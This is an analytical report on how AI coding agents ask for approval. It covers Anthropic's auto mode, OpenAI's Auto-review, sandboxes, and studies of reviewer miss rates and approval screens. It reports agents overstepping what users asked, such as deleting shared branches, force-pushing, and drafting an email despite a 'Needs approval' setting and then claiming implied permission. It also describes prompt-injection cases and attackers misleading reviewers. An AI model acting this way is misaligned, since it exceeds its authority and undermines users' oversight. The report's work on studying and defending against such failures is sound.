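With number matching, the login screen shows a number that the account owner has to type into their phone. When an attacker is logging in, the number is on the attacker's screen, so a sleepy or irritated owner has no number to type and can't easily approve the login by mistake. Microsoft made number matching compulsory for push approvals in its Authenticator app in May 2023. Under its 2025 authentication guidelines, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) no longer accepts methods in which the user compares two codes and then presses "approve,"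 because people may approve without comparing. The user has to transfer a secret from one device to the other instead.

An attacker can still phone the victim and read out the number, or show it on a fake login page. Security keys are small devices that check the website's address, so the owner doesn't have to notice that the page is fake. No attacker in Google's data got past a key, though there were few attempts.

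### Friction tied to measured fraud

European payment law requires strong authentication for most online payments, meaning two independent proofs such as a password and a phone. But a provider may skip it for a payment that its software rates as low-risk, up to a limit that depends on the provider's own fraud record. The European Commission's technical standards of 2018 set these maximum fraud rates:

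| Payment of up to | Online card payments | Online credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

The fraud rate is the value of fraudulent payments divided by the value of all online payments of that type. A provider whose rate stays above a limit for two quarters in a row loses the exemption at that level until its rate has been back under the limit for a quarter. To use the exemption, a provider must also check each payment as it happens for signs such as unusual spending or an abnormal location.

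Multiplying each fraud-rate limit by the largest payment it allows gives a rough ceiling on the expected loss from one unauthenticated payment. For cards, the ceilings are 13, 15 and 5 cents. They vary by a factor of three, while the fraud rate the rules tolerate is thirteen times as high for small card payments as for large ones. A company would set roughly similar limits if it weighed the expected loss against the burden of an interruption.

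The scheme usefully lets a provider ask for strong authentication less often only while its fraud rate stays low. One weakness is that this rate includes payments that went through strong authentication, so a provider with many well-protected payments can have a higher fraud rate on the payments it exempts and still qualify.

Strong authentication also does little against a criminal who persuades the customer to make the payment, because the real customer passes every check. The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank put payment fraud in the European Economic Area at €4.2 billion in 2024, up from €3.5 billion in 2023, and said fraudsters were adapting to strong authentication.

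The successor law, the Payment Services Regulation, addresses part of this problem. According to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026), banks would have to refund consumers tricked by someone posing as their bank, unless the bank has objective reasons to suspect fraud or gross negligence by the customer. The regulation also links refunds to a bank's failure to monitor transactions, according to Mondaq. Both rules move losses toward the company that decides how much friction to apply, which gives it a reason to set that level well.

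The regulation also lets customers set their own spending limits, and an increase made by app or phone takes effect only after four hours by default. Customers can shorten the delay or switch it off, but that change is delayed too. A fraudster therefore can't talk someone into removing the protection and emptying the account in a single phone call.

None of this applies yet. Berryman (2026), in *Two EU sites, two clocks*, reports that the Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, backed the text by 27 votes to 0 on October 29. A committee of the European Parliament approved it on December 1, and the Parliament's schedule lists the final vote for December 14. In April, Clifford Chance (2026) expected the rules to apply in the first half of 2028, assuming publication by early summer. The rules apply 21 months after they enter into force, so the earliest date now looks like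 about October 2028. Until then, the 2018 limits stand.

### Requests that most people decline

Websites create a different problem for browsers by repeatedly asking to send notifications, which few visitors want. Bilogrevic and colleagues (2021) found in *Shhh...be quiet!* that these requests made up 74 percent of all permission requests in Chrome. Users granted only 10 percent of the notification requests on desktop computers and 21 percent on Android phones.

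In February 2020, Chrome introduced a quieter request for notification permission that people can ignore, such as a small icon in the address bar. It appears for users who repeatedly decline notifications and on sites where most visitors decline them. In a test with more than 40 million users, it cut unnecessary actions on these requests by up to 30 percent and changed the grant rate by less than 5 percent. Chrome could interrupt people less and still leave nearly everyone with the outcome they would have chosen.

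This is safe because no response counts as a refusal. Someone who overlooks the icon gets no notifications, and can change that later. Applying the same logic to Claude Code would be riskier. Its users approve nearly all of its requests, but if a developer dropped the ones that people rarely turn down, those actions would run without approval, including the rare harmful one. Evidence about what people usually choose justifies far less when the mistake is a deleted folder instead of a missed notification.

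### What carries over to AI agents

Developers can borrow several of these methods. Before turning on a risk score, a company can replay logged actions and count how many approval requests each threshold would have produced, separately for heavy and occasional users. Smoothing the score would also help, since a new file in a folder the agent uses every day should get a lower risk score than an upload to a new server. A company could also let its agent skip requests for actions that could do more harm, but only while the rate of harm measured by inspections stays below a limit. And it could delay any change that loosens an important standing rule, so that a user who is in a hurry or following an attacker's instructions has time to reconsider.

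The risk score itself carries over less well to AI agents. A login system has to judge whether someone is the account's owner, which doesn't depend on what the owner wants that day. Whether an agent should delete a folder does depend on what its user has asked for, so the same deletion can be right one day and wrong the next. New behavior is also weaker evidence of a problem, because an agent's job often includes doing things it hasn't done before. If an attacker takes control of the agent through prompt injection, the harmful command can come from the user's own account, computer and location, so those signals look normal.

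Developers of agents also have fewer labeled examples to learn from than developers of login systems. Account owners complain when a stranger locks them out, and LinkedIn has a team that investigates such reports. Even so, Telenor had only 87 confirmed takeovers among 12.5 million successful logins, or about one in 144,000. Login systems make up for this shortage with indirect evidence, such as millions of failed attempts and lists of addresses that attackers have used elsewhere. One victim's report can also protect others when thieves reuse the same network. When an agent misunderstands one sentence from one user, there is no such evidence, and the user may never notice the damage.

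Google Cloud already advises developers to require a step-up check when estimated risk passes a threshold, either at sign-in or before a sensitive action. Such a check would stop a thief from using someone else's agent, and a chatbot can use proof of identity to decide who gets sensitive capabilities. But proof of identity doesn't show whether the agent has understood its instructions. Number matching has the same limit. It works at login because the attacker and the owner are looking at different screens. An agent's user is already in the right session, and copying a number won't reveal that the agent chose the wrong folder.

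Asking only when an agent's risk score is high would also interrupt people with unusual work the most. An accountant who deletes thousands of old records every January, or a researcher who downloads from obscure servers, may get many more requests than a colleague whose agent edits the same few documents. They would spend more time answering and, if their attention wears down as the testers' did, would be less likely to catch a harmful request. A company should therefore check how many requests different users get, and let someone with an unusual but legitimate routine approve it once, within narrow limits, instead of justifying it every time.

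## Can an automated reviewer take over routine approvals?

A language model can compare an agent's command with what the user asked for, which a login system's risk score cannot do. Anthropic described a reviewer of this kind for Claude Code, called auto mode, in March 2026, and OpenAI released one for its coding agent, Codex, in April. In both products, a second model now answers most of the approval prompts that users used to answer themselves.

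### How auto mode decides

Auto mode sends only some of the agent's actions to the reviewer. According to Anthropic's documentation as of late November 2026, it applies the user's standing rules first, but suspends any "allow" rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, such as the Python rules that many users had written. Otherwise the commands most able to do damage would bypass the reviewer.

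Next, actions that only read or search run without review, as do edits to files inside the project. Reading changes nothing, and Anthropic reasons that users can check project edits through version control, which keeps earlier versions of the files. Some edits still go to the reviewer, including changes to the version history and to Claude Code's settings.

Everything else goes to the reviewer, including most shell commands, web requests and tasks that the agent hands to other agents. The first stage is a fast filter that answers only yes or no and is instructed to err toward blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage takes the same material and reasons through the case. The second stage can clear flagged actions but does not check the ones that the filter passed, so it removes false alarms but also lets a few more harmful actions through.

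The reviewer compares each action with a list of things to block, then with a list of exceptions, and finally with what the user authorized. Anthropic adapted its examples from a log of internal incidents. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (lines of work in a code project), and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server. Another said "cancel my job," and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

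Anthropic designed the reviewer never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user consents. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. When Claude Code recognizes that a command would delete the home directory or the whole disk, it shows the user in the terminal an approval request with a two-minute countdown and treats silence as a refusal.

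When the reviewer blocks an action, it normally gives the agent a reason, and the agent looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent, 20 false alarms would take about 5,000 harmless reviewed actions. If a session reaches 20 blocks much sooner, there is probably another problem, such as a reviewer that lacks information about the user's systems or an agent that keeps trying something it shouldn't.

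The limit of three still leaves room for a harmful action to get through. Suppose an agent tries three versions of the action, and the reviewer has an independent 17 percent chance of missing each one. The chance that at least one gets through is 43 percent. The real figure is probably lower, because a reviewer that blocks one version is likely to block a similar one. In unattended runs, there is nobody to ask when the agent reaches the limit. The March design ended the run at that point, but by late November Claude Code only blocked the action and let the agent continue.

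### Why the reviewer doesn't read the agent's explanations

The reviewer reads the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and a file of standing instructions for the project. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because the agent might talk the reviewer into a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had implicitly approved a deletion. It also removes what the tools return, since a web page or file may contain a prompt injection. The reviewer can often judge an action without this material. If a file tells the agent to send passwords to a website and the agent tries to, the reviewer only has to notice that the user never asked for that.

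Anthropic tested two other inputs for the reviewer. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made it miss more overreach, perhaps because a shorter transcript is easier to follow. With only the tool calls, it had the lowest miss rate but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

Under the chosen design, the reviewer cannot determine where a detail came from. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the agent may have looked it up or made it up. Anthropic has since filled some gaps by having the surrounding software supply facts directly. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved changes to a project, the software checks for any and reports the result to the reviewer.

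The reviewer also enforces conditions that the user states in conversation, such as "don't push." It rereads the transcript at each check to find them, so Anthropic warns that a condition can be lost when the software compresses the conversation. Yue suspected the same failure when her agent deleted her email. A second model doesn't remove that danger if it relies on the same compressed conversation. Anthropic recommends a "deny" rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

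### How often it is wrong

In tests published in March, auto mode wrongly flagged 0.4 percent of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents. It missed 17 percent of real cases of overreach, but there were only 52 of them. It also missed 5.7 percent of 1,000 invented attempts to send data to outsiders.

The 17 percent miss rate is the most relevant of these figures and the least precise. It reflects about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. Anthropic drew those cases from actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed. The reviewer has since moved to a newer default model.

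In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but mistook a loosely related remark for consent. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to shared code). The agent then tries a force push, which can overwrite other people's work on the server, and the reviewer treats the request as permission. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the reviewer's instructions, but every rewrite did more harm than good.

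The November documentation requires the user to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, so "you can force-push" doesn't authorize a force-push unless the user also names the branch. Consent normally covers a single action. This strict rule helps only if the reviewer applies it correctly, which the tests that Anthropic published in August mostly did not measure.

### The comparison with people

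In Anthropic's August study, auto mode caught 89 percent of the planted commands, while human testers caught 13.6 percent. Auto mode's catch rate did not fall as sessions grew longer. It blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers rejected 6 that it had allowed.

By those counts, requiring a command to pass both auto mode and the tester would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0 percent, with auto mode alone, to 89.6 percent. Testers rejected about 15 percent of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5 percent of those it missed. The commands that auto mode misses seem to be harder for people to catch too, so a distracted user is a poor second check.

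The planted commands were an easy test in one respect, because each appeared in the middle of unrelated work and the reviewer probably didn't often have to decide whether the tester had consented. Anthropic doesn't report auto mode's false-alarm rate in this test.

Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to insert artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some of the attacks that had worked, and Anthropic improved the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the systems it was protecting. Apollo then retested it, partly with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12 percent to 7 percent. The results on the unseen attacks are better evidence, because the overall rate includes attacks that Anthropic had studied. Among the unseen attacks, the improved reviewer caught about half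 of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2 percent of those the earlier version had caught. Anthropic doesn't report whether the changes raised the false-alarm rate.

The third comparison uses real sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. A model graded how much harm each session contained and how explicitly the user had asked for that harm. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a live database, appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

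Nobody assigned users to the two modes at random, so the difference may come from the work rather than the reviewer. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves, and those who follow that advice do their most dangerous work in manual mode. The flagging can also distort the rates. Suppose each mode produced 10 seriously harmful sessions out of the same total, but the safety systems flagged 160 sessions in manual mode and 420 in auto mode. The share of flagged sessions that were seriously harmful would be about 6.3 percent in manual mode and 2.4 percent in auto mode, even though both modes did equal harm. But agents work longer without interruption in auto mode, which gives them more chances to cause harm and makes the low figure more impressive.

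Anthropic also cites the block rate at the payroll company Gusto as evidence that auto mode is useful, but this evidence is weak because false alarms alone could produce that rate. About 10 percent of Gusto's sessions included a block. With a false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent, a session of 26 harmless reviewed actions has about a 10 percent chance of at least one block.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from August 14, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps on those plans. By late November, according to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode was the built-in default on every plan for Claude Code in a terminal or in VS Code. Users who had already chosen another mode could keep it, and organizations could switch auto mode off. Manual approval remained the default for organizations using Anthropic's settings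 for US health-privacy law. It was also the default for unattended runs, where Claude Code denies any action that needs approval if nobody has arranged that approval.

### OpenAI's separate reviewer

By default, Codex runs in a sandbox where it can edit files in its workspace and run commands without network access. It has to request approval for anything beyond that. When Auto-review is on, a separate model answers those requests. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) argues for a separate reviewer because the main agent is under pressure to finish the task and may treat an approval as another obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run.

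In an example of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The automated reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 (99 percent) and denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have stopped the work 720 times, so the reviewer reduced stops by a factor of 240 in this example, and by a factor of about 200 in general.

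OpenAI measured the reviewer's 99 percent approval rate on requests that users had themselves approved. The rate shows only that the reviewer rarely blocks requests users would approve, because a program that approved everything would have scored 100 percent.

The evidence on harmful actions comes from artificial cases. Auto-review missed 9.7 percent of the overreach. It missed 0.7 percent of prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data, but 9.8 percent once the test also included destructive deletions and tampering. Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewer let most of those extra cases through because they were not serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed. It missed 3.9 percent in a third test with harder cases, but that test counted a case as caught if the reviewer objected to any action in it, which is easier than stopping the harmful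 one. None of these rates is directly comparable with Anthropic's 17 percent, which came from real sessions.

Codex's reviewer reads more than Claude Code's does. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation as of May 2026, it receives the agent's visible updates and tool results, but not its hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also look up missing facts. It could therefore find out where "job abc123" came from, but it also reads text that an attacker may have written.

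Anthropic commissioned a comparison of the two products from Trajectory Labs, which tested 72 prompt injections ten times each in July 2026. Anthropic reports that none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 percent succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Most of that gap comes from the models being reviewed. Without a reviewer, the attacks succeeded 0.09 percent of the time against Claude models and 19.03 percent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto-review therefore cut successful attacks by about two-thirds, while auto mode had very few successful attacks to prevent. OpenAI has updated Auto-review since the test.

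Neither company offers its reviewer as a guarantee, and in OpenAI's own tests attackers could mislead Auto-review into approving commands.

When the reviewer denies three requests in a row, or ten of the last 50, Codex stops the current turn. A user can overrule a denial, but the override is much narrower than a "don't ask again" button because it allows only one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer checks the retry too.

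### Sandboxes, which remove the question

In OpenAI's example, the sandbox handled 93 percent of the actions before any reviewer read them. Anthropic reported in *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) that sandboxing cut approval requests by 84 percent in its internal use.

A sandbox applies the same limits to every command, so nobody has to judge each action separately. It doesn't depend on inferring what the user wanted, and nothing said in the conversation can be mistaken for consent.

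Sandboxes also take work to maintain. Anthropic notes that users have to configure each new capability, and that tasks needing the network or the host computer break the isolation. Users who tire of this work may remove the protection. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users had let every command beginning with "python" run outside the sandbox. One configuration file gave standing permission to start another copy of Codex with its protections off.

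A sandbox also does not protect what is inside it. A sandboxed command in Claude Code can still delete the folder the agent is working in, and the user loses those files if there is no other copy. The boundary therefore has to fit the work. When too many routine actions reach the reviewer, OpenAI advises users to adjust the boundary first, for instance by adding a folder the agent regularly needs, rather than teaching the reviewer to keep approving the same requests.

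Sandboxing and automated review also work together. When a sandboxed command in Claude Code needs network access, the agent lists the addresses, and the reviewer judges them along with the command. Approval gives only that command access to those addresses.

### Harm that the command doesn't show

A sandbox can also give a reviewer better evidence. Programmers often type "make clean" to delete temporary files, but the command runs whatever instructions the project stores under that name, which may include deleting the source code. A reviewer that reads only the command can't tell whether they do.

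*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a system that runs an agent's command before judging it. Caper saves a copy of the sandbox, runs the command in the original and holds back the output. It then gives a reviewing model a short report of the files that changed, the connections the command attempted and any secrets it read. If the reviewer approves, Caper keeps the changes; otherwise, it restores the saved copy and tells the agent what was wrong.

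They tested this on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly destroyed a file, each paired with a harmless version, and on a more varied set of 682 tasks from an existing benchmark. The table gives the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm.

| Reviewer | Hidden harm | Varied tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 19.7% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 62.7% | 14.8% |
| Caper | 7.8% | 6.7% |

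Wu and colleagues ran auto mode with other companies' models as both the agent and the reviewer, so they did not test the product as Anthropic ships it. But when they put Caper into Claude Code with the same two models, harm on the first set fell from 62.7 to 6.9 percent. The improvement therefore came from the evidence, not from a more capable reviewer.

A stricter reviewer is a poor substitute for that evidence. Wu and colleagues' own reviewer blocked 61.8 percent of the harmless twins without the report on effects, but only 1.0 percent with it. Running the command first adds about half a second to each approved command. The method works only for effects that the software can undo, so Caper's sandbox has no network access and can't test what sending an email would do.

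### When the request is unclear

A report of a command's effects doesn't help if nobody knows whether the user wanted those effects. In *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), Ji, Li and colleagues tested auto mode in April on 128 requests for work such as cleaning up servers. Each request had a clear goal but left open which items it covered, how far the effects should reach or how much risk was acceptable. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81 percent of those that went too far.

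One reason is that 36.8 percent of the actions were edits to project files, which skip the reviewer. When the usual command was missing, agents often edited the underlying records directly. In cleanup tasks, where this gap did the most damage, the miss rate was 92.9 percent. Anthropic argues that people can check such edits later, which is reasonable for code that a colleague will read but weaker for a file that other software acts on immediately.

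The skipped edits explain only part of the failure. Among the 160 actions that the reviewer did judge, it flagged 29.7 percent of the harmful ones and 31.9 percent of the harmless ones. On these tasks, its verdicts therefore gave practically no information about which actions exceeded the user's authority, which is worse than the headline figure of 81 percent suggests.

Ji and colleagues deliberately chose difficult requests, and they attribute the gap between their result and Anthropic's 17 percent to the difference in workload. They also tested an early version of auto mode. Still, the published miss rates for auto mode form a pattern.

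| Harmful actions | Auto mode's miss rate |
|---|---|
| Invented attempts to send data out (Anthropic) | 5.7% |
| Planted dangerous commands (Anthropic) | 11% |
| Real overreach (Anthropic) | 17% |
| Ambiguous requests, reviewed actions only (Ji and colleagues) | 70.3% |
| Ambiguous requests, all actions (Ji and colleagues) | 81.0% |

The reviewer is good at catching commands that are visibly dangerous but bad at judging cases that depend on what the user meant. How well it protects someone therefore depends partly on how precisely they write their requests.

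A reviewer can allow too much even when the user's request is clear. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured what reviewers would allow if an agent proposed actions its task didn't need. In one task, a user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment. The researchers checked whether each reviewer would also let the agent redirect a different standing payment to a stranger. They weighted each unneeded action by how much harm it could do.

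By that measure, auto mode allowed about 30 percent of the unneeded actions, while four research systems allowed between 8 and 13 percent. Auto mode reduced the share of tasks that the agent completed by only 3.4 percentage points, while some of the research systems reduced it by far more, up to 46 points. But one research system, Progent, which writes a narrow list of permitted actions for each task, allowed about 10 percent of the unneeded actions and didn't reduce task completion when it used the stronger of two models. The tasks involved banking, travel and office work, though, while Anthropic built auto mode for coding. The researchers could also score auto mode only on actions that its agent proposed.

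### Who supplies the intent?

In their survey of 21 agent products, Wang and colleagues argue that people must stay involved because only they can say what they intend. Some decisions depend on facts that the request leaves out, such as whether a folder matters to the user, and a more capable model can't recover information that nobody gave it. The results on ambiguous requests roughly fit this argument.

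Wang and colleagues support their view that people are indispensable by writing that, as of April 2026, no product trusted a model alone to decide whether an action was safe, and none screened actions by risk before asking the user. Both claims were already out of date, because in March Anthropic had described auto mode for Claude Code, one of the 21 products they surveyed. They can therefore no longer cite agreement across the industry as proof.

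The argument about intent still holds, but it doesn't require people to approve every action. A user can supply intent in the original request, by correcting a plan or by answering a question. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which letting coding agents ask for clarification improved their success by up to 74 percent. According to Anthropic's documentation, however, auto mode nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, unless the user's instructions call for them. That reduces interruptions, but on an ambiguous task it removes the question that could have settled what the user wanted. For example, an agent told to "clean up old branches" could ask whether to include shared branches or only those on the user's computer, which no reviewer could work out from the request alone.

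People also need to know when a model is deciding for them. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in late May and early June and found that they gave users little transparency or control. In the Claude chatbot, Claude created an email draft without asking, even though they had set the permission to "Needs approval." Its later explanation was that their request had implied permission. The only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked," so users could not require Claude to ask every time. Codex did better because its Auto-review setting was visible and off by default, but users could turn it on only for all tools at once.

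Claude Code's auto mode was not among the five, and Michael and Roesner note that its users can freely switch it off. It also keeps a list of recently blocked actions, where the user can approve a retry. The list helps users correct false alarms, but it doesn't help them catch harmful actions that the reviewer allowed, because those never appear on it.

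## What should an approval request show, and do rules set in advance help?

An automated reviewer may return uncertain cases to a person, who can judge only what the screen shows. Coding agents usually show a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Codex. A user asked it to replace one word in a file, and the approval request showed a script of several chained commands, with an error check before the edit and a search after it. Pressing one of the buttons would have stopped future requests about "sed -i," the command that makes the edit, and so let the agent edit any file that way without asking.

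Short commands can hide even more, as the "make clean" example showed. Describing the action in plain language can help, but it isn't enough when the harm comes from something the agent did earlier.

### A harmless step in a forbidden task

Hossain and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only." The agent reads a vendor's note that contains a prompt injection, copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and asks for approval to send it to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor, the agent is allowed to send files, and the file name looks harmless. Only the file's contents are forbidden, and the request doesn't show them.

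Hossain and colleagues designed an approval request that picks out the steps that matter, so the user doesn't have to find the evidence in a full log of the agent's steps. The request quotes the user's original restriction and shows the exact file and recipient. Above the buttons, it states the combined effect of the agent's steps, in this case that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The user can open the recorded steps behind that statement. A separate program records the steps and tracks which files the agent used to make others, so the request doesn't rely on the agent's own account.

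They tested this design on 80 unpaid volunteers, who made 960 decisions. Each of four groups of 20 saw a different kind of request. Half of the requests were harmful. The 45 percent catch rate mentioned earlier came from the group that saw the plainest version.

| What the request showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension score | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
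| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged as a consequence summary | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33 seconds |

Nearly three-quarters of the fall in unsafe approvals came simply from giving people the facts. The last two rows differ only in how the request arranged those facts, and the gain between them is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, the summary lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the plausible range is from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase.

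The summary took about 17 seconds longer than the plainest request, and people turned down about six more harmless requests in every hundred. If the user's time is worth $60 an hour and a harmless action is worth $5, as in the earlier examples, the summary adds about $0.57 to the cost of each request. The catch rate is 31 points higher, so if 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, the summary is worth using when the harm would cost more than about $1,900. Sending a customer list outside the company would meet that threshold, but most of what an agent does in a day would not. The real threshold is probably higher, because harmful requests are much rarer in ordinary use.

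The summary didn't help when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with the summary and 7 of 30 with the log, perhaps because one sentence can't convey how data passed through three or four files.

A summary also adds a risk, because people may trust it when it is wrong. In a separate test, the recording program detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and marked six as having too little evidence to judge. A missed violation could produce a reassuring summary, and Hossain and colleagues haven't tested whether people would notice the error.

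The same program can also block actions without asking anyone. With blocking on, one agent carried out harmful actions in 6 of 120 runs instead of 52, and completed 100 of 120 harmless tasks instead of 104. People who saw the best of the four requests still approved about a quarter of the harmful actions. Software should therefore block an action when it can detect that the action breaks the user's instruction. Hossain and colleagues suggest asking the person about the cases the software can't settle, and telling them what evidence is missing.

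### Rules that put off the decision

An approval request can quote the user's restriction only if the user stated one. Products can collect restrictions in advance as standing rules. Yan compared such rules with asking about every action and with using an automated reviewer.

The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an assistant through the same simulated day of email, travel and errands. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 were overreach. One group approved or rejected each action. For the second group, an automated reviewer let 8 of the necessary actions run and referred the other 3, along with all 7 cases of overreach, to the participant.

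The third group began by choosing "allow," "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. Five necessary actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

| | Asked about every action | Automated reviewer | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Approval requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
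| Overreach stopped | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Standing rules stopped the least overreach. After adjustment, they stopped 20.1 percentage points less than asking about every action and 14.5 points less than the automated reviewer, though the second difference was no longer statistically significant once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Participants in all three groups felt about equally in control.

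Most of the rules only postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The "ask" rules turned 199 cases of overreach into approval requests, and participants approved 133 of them. Only 15 cases ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

Choosing "ask" was often sensible. Three of the four categories contained both necessary actions and overreach, so a firm rule would sometimes be wrong, and "never" rules blocked 11 necessary actions. In the fourth category, private information, every action was overreach, so "never" would have been right every time. But participants couldn't know that in advance, and 23 of 35 chose "ask."

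If they had then rejected overreach as often as the first group, the rules would have stopped about 61 percent of it with 40 percent fewer requests. But they approved much more, and it is unclear why.

People who strongly objected to a kind of action could choose "never," so those who still got requests about it were more willing to approve. But this explains only about 6 of the 26 percentage points between the two groups' approval rates. Even with the actions that rules blocked included, 60 percent of overreach went through in the standing-rules group, compared with 40 percent in the first group. The gap also can't be explained by overreach being rarer among the standing-rules group's requests, because it made up about half of them, compared with only 39 percent in the first group.

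Setting rules may have reassured people that they had already taken precautions. Yan's data can't test this idea, but they show that participants often went against their stated intentions. Before the simulated day, participants said what they would want in similar situations. In 56 cases, someone said "never," later set the rule to "ask," and then got a request for that kind of overreach. Participants approved the request in 24 of these cases. Some may have had good reason to change their minds once they saw the details.

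Yan's recruitment method weakens the study. The software first assigned people to groups at random, but only 16 of the first 94 usable participants ended up with standing rules. Yan then recruited 19 more for that group alone. These late recruits didn't create the result, because the gap between standing rules and asking every time was larger without them, at 25 points. But the small size of the original group is still a concern, because chance would rarely produce it if the software gave each group equal odds. Some people may have quit when they reached the extra step of setting rules, and those who stayed may have been unusually agreeable.

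The study also covered one short session with nothing real at stake. The session had only eighteen actions, so the rules had little opportunity to make up for the effort of setting them. They saved 13 seconds compared with asking every time, a difference that could be due to chance. Someone who used the same four rules for a year would save far more time and might also learn which rules to tighten.

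The automated reviewer referred every case of overreach to a person, and people approved 46 percent of them. If it had blocked everything it referred, it would have stopped all the overreach but also three of the 11 necessary actions, including the $35 ride to the airport. The requests described each action plainly but left out that it went beyond the task. Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that quoting the task would have helped, though Yan didn't try it.

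People might find it easier to commit to narrower rules. Yan suggests that after someone repeatedly approves messages to the same person, the product could offer to allow messages to that person and keep asking about new recipients. A rule can also name what the user wants to protect, rather than naming a command. In Zhong and colleagues' system, a user can forbid access to a folder of passwords, and the ban holds whichever command the agent tries.

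Rules about consequences are harder to enforce, because software has to determine which actions they cover. Yan had a language model sort software tools into categories from their descriptions, then simulated "never" rules. Of the tools that the rules should have blocked, 14 percent got through. In their survey of 21 proposed permission systems, Michael and Roesner found none that fully combined low effort for users, precisely defined rules and enforcement that doesn't depend on a model's judgment.

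### Predicting what the user would say

If people won't commit to rules, software could try to infer them from past choices. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked about 200 people whether an imaginary assistant could share particular data with particular tools, such as a passport number with a travel booking service. People could answer "always" or "never," or say yes or no for now and ask to be consulted next time. The researchers then built a model that predicts a person's answers from their earlier ones and from the answers of people who chose similarly.

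The model was right 85.1 percent of the time. When it answered only the 25.9 percent of requests it was most confident about, its accuracy rose to 94.4 percent. For people with no history of choices, accuracy was 66.9 percent, and a history from one to four tasks raised it to 77.7 percent.

About 69 percent of the answers in the test were "always," so a program that approved every request would have been slightly more accurate than the model was for new users. The test also left out every answer in which someone wanted to be asked again. On average, participants answered "always" or "never" to only about 45 percent of requests, so the model's accuracy on the rest is unknown.

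Overall, it would have shared data in 15.2 percent of the cases where the user had said "never," but its mistakes depended on the kind of data. With payment details it was too cautious, refusing 87.5 percent of the sharing that users would have allowed. Wu and colleagues suggest returning uncertain cases to the user, but at the stricter confidence level the user would have to decide about three requests in four.

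The main problem with predicting people's decisions is that the model copies their mistakes, and a more accurate model would still do so. When participants wrongly believed that a tool needed some piece of data, they agreed to share it 78 percent of the time. A perfect predictor of the people who set standing rules in Yan's study would have approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Prediction can save people from repeating a harmless preference, such as letting a music app see what they listen to, but it doesn't protect them from actions they would approve by mistake.

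### Undoing instead of asking

To answer an approval request, people have to guess whether they will regret an action. If software can reverse the action, they can look at the result instead. How much this helps depends on how much of the damage agents do is reversible, and Zhong and colleagues offer some evidence. They collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dated February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 207 described actual harm or a demonstrated attack, and the rest described weaknesses.

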